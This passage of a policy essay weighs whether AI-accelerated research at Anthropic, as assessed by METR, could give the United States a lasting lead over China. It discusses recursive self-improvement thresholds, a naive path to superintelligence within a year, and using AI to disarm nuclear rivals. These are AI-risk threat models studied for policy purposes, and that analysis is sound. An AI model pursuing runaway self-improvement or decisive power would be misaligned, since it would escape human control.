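These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this increase, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

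The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up soon become the bottleneck. If AI did four-fifths of a job ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only 3.6 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic then gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks, and METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

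METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far, because outsiders saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. But the public can't check most of this evidence, as METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also warns that the test scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. A real acceleration seems likely, but its size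 is much less certain, and METR examined only one company.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Research that doubles in speed may then stay at that speed. A lead in ability would keep growing only if AI progress kept accelerating even when the developer added no staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration and works out when it would happen.

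They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that tripling research effort eventually triples training efficiency, which adds about seven points to the score. The loop sustains itself if a model seven points better can triple the research effort again. For that to happen, each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

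To estimate the actual growth in productivity per point, the economists compared two Claude models released since February 2025, which were 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The loop was too weak to sustain itself even at that rate, which the economists thought was probably exaggerated. They also think the loop is getting stronger.

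In polls that METR reviewed in the autumn, Anthropic employees put the boost from the latest internal model at about 12 times, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A boost that grows by 15 per cent a point doubles in five points, so if the staff were right and the newer model was less than five points better than Mythos 5, the loop had passed the threshold. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need chips.

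Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure with a different argument. She works at METR but did not take part in the review. She reasons that if models improve twice as fast without faster growth in compute, developers must be finding better methods two to three times as fast. Their supply of chips for experiments hasn't grown any faster, so their labour must be four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now because the easiest ideas have already been found. If this compounds, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, and that AI caused nearly all of the doubling.

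*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples. The robots quickly clear the low branches, and then people have to climb for the rest. METR saw something like this when it had six models work on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Contributors had already made the training 33 times as fast, and the models, with budgets of up to $10,000, sped it up only a little more.

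Fast progress alone can't show whether AI self-improvement has become a runaway loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that self-improvement can pass that threshold before anybody notices an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without passing it. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but had little confidence in that finding. Planning on a runaway loop or ruling one out therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

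### Acting before a rival catches up

A lead that stayed at six months could still be decisive if the leader used it in time. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new ability in hacking or automatic targeting in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for software, but a government that wanted thousands of missile interceptors would still need factories, trained crews and tests, which would probably take much longer than six months.

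A hacking advantage also shrinks as defenders fix their software. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. A hospital or power company may take years to install such fixes, so a leader could still steal many secrets or plant software for later use. That would do lasting harm but fall far short of disarming a nuclear power.

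America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs at the time and did not want another world war. Strong AI might give its owner more usable forms of power than the bomb did, but the owner would still have to be willing to use them.

A leader would also have to trust an untested plan. To disarm China, the United States would have to find nearly every missile and submarine on the first attempt, and one mistake could lead to the destruction of a city. Aschenbrenner's argument that AI could overcome nuclear weapons assumed a lead of a couple of years, about four times the present gap.

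### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks proponents of the race argument exaggerate the value of being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from new manufacturing methods because it trained more mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead partly because it was better at spreading the use of computers.

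New technologies take time to spread. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not greatly raise the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around electric motors. If AI spread at a similar pace, a six-month lead would make little difference.

This view implies that a government should worry less about the best model and more about whether hospitals and small firms can use a decent one. It doesn't imply that China will win. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

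Strong AI might break the pattern, because it could do much of the work of installing itself. Factories needed electricians to install electric motors, but a company might be able to start using an AI accountant just by signing up for a service. Laws, habits and old equipment would still slow adoption, but probably not for 40 years. Ding's theory also concerns economic growth over decades, so it gives little reason to dismiss the fear of a sudden attack.

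Rivals can copy an AI model much faster than they can copy a factory system. OpenAI released the first version of o1, which reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, four months later. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on a ranking based on user votes and Alibaba's scored 1,449, according to Stanford HAI (2026). A 54-point gap means users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time. But these votes are a poor guide to research ability, where the gap may be wider.

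A leader's models are harder to copy if it keeps the best ones private. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen, and rivals can't distill a model they can't access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly because publishing the reasons for the speed-up could hand others "a roadmap". His reasoning implies that rivals could use the methods if they knew them, so the lead may last only while the methods stay secret.

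### What China is aiming at

China might not be trying to build strong AI first. Its AI+ plan, issued in August 2025, is mostly about using AI. It targets take-up of AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. This is close to what Ding would recommend. Beijing's reluctance to import H200 chips also suggests that it will accept slower models in return for independence, although rationing could also explain the reluctance.

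Leaders of Chinese companies describe larger ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has called AGI the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the aim was superintelligence. Such statements also attract engineers and investors, so they may exaggerate what the companies expect to do soon.

State spending doesn't settle whether China is determined to win an AI race. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. The four largest American technology companies planned to invest more than $300 billion that year, much of it in data centres. A government determined to win would presumably spend more than $8 billion, but China also put 344 billion yuan into a chip fund in 2024, and there is no reliable public total for what local governments and state banks add.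 Anthropic, which regards Beijing as highly motivated to lead, puts state support for AI and chips at tens of billions of dollars.

Analysts disagree about China's AI aims partly because its official language is vague. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong* AI, which can mean AGI or just general-purpose AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees no good evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University, argue that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, including robots and systems modelled on the brain, and that Americans who watch only its language models will miss this.

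The public evidence best fits the view that China's government wants AI used everywhere and made at home, while a few Chinese companies want to build strong AI. This is somewhat reassuring about the present but is a weaker guide to 2028, because the government could change its aims within weeks if it saw an American model transform warfare. It could not build the chips as quickly, so supporters of controls can accept this account of China's aims and still want to limit its compute.

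### Whether a rival would attack first

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a country that feared losing the race would sabotage the leader's AI projects. Sabotage would shrink the lead, so an advantage that looked permanent in a forecast might not last.

A rival's threat to attack can restrain the leader only if the rival notices the danger in time. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not better research, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI-assisted research rather than faster growth in training compute. China might therefore attack too late, or attack early because it could not tell how much time it had.

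Sabotage has a mixed record. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret nuclear programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites. They sounded out the Soviet Union, which wasn't interested, and decided against an attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

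These attacks were on countries without nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would risk nuclear war, so China would probably prefer hacking, which it could deny, even though the delay would be shorter. The threat of sabotage makes permanent dominance less likely, but the leading country can't assume China will be cautious.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic could test the research loop directly by giving some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same number of people and chips. If the newer model were five points better, the teams using it would have to make about twice as much research progress to reach the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Repeated reviews like METR's at several companies would show whether the pace kept rising or settled at the new level.

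A government could test the military advantage by simulating a cyberattack in which the best model attacks a network defended by a model six or twelve months older. If the older model usually held off the attack, a short lead would not be decisive in hacking. Ding's view could be tested by comparing productivity growth in countries that have the best models with growth in those that adopt ordinary models most widely.

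If the loop turns out to sustain itself, strict limits on chips, weights and access to the best research models make sense, even at a high cost in trade. An agreement with China that both sides can verify also makes sense, because the same finding would give China its strongest motive for sabotage.

If a lead in AI matters but doesn't grow, the United States could focus export controls on hacking and weapons abilities, delaying access to them for a few months while hospitals, power companies and allies repair their systems.

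If spreading the technology matters most, the better investments are training, reliable electricity and help for small firms. Broad restrictions on ordinary customers would then do more harm than good, though a ban on sales to the Chinese army would still be easy to defend.
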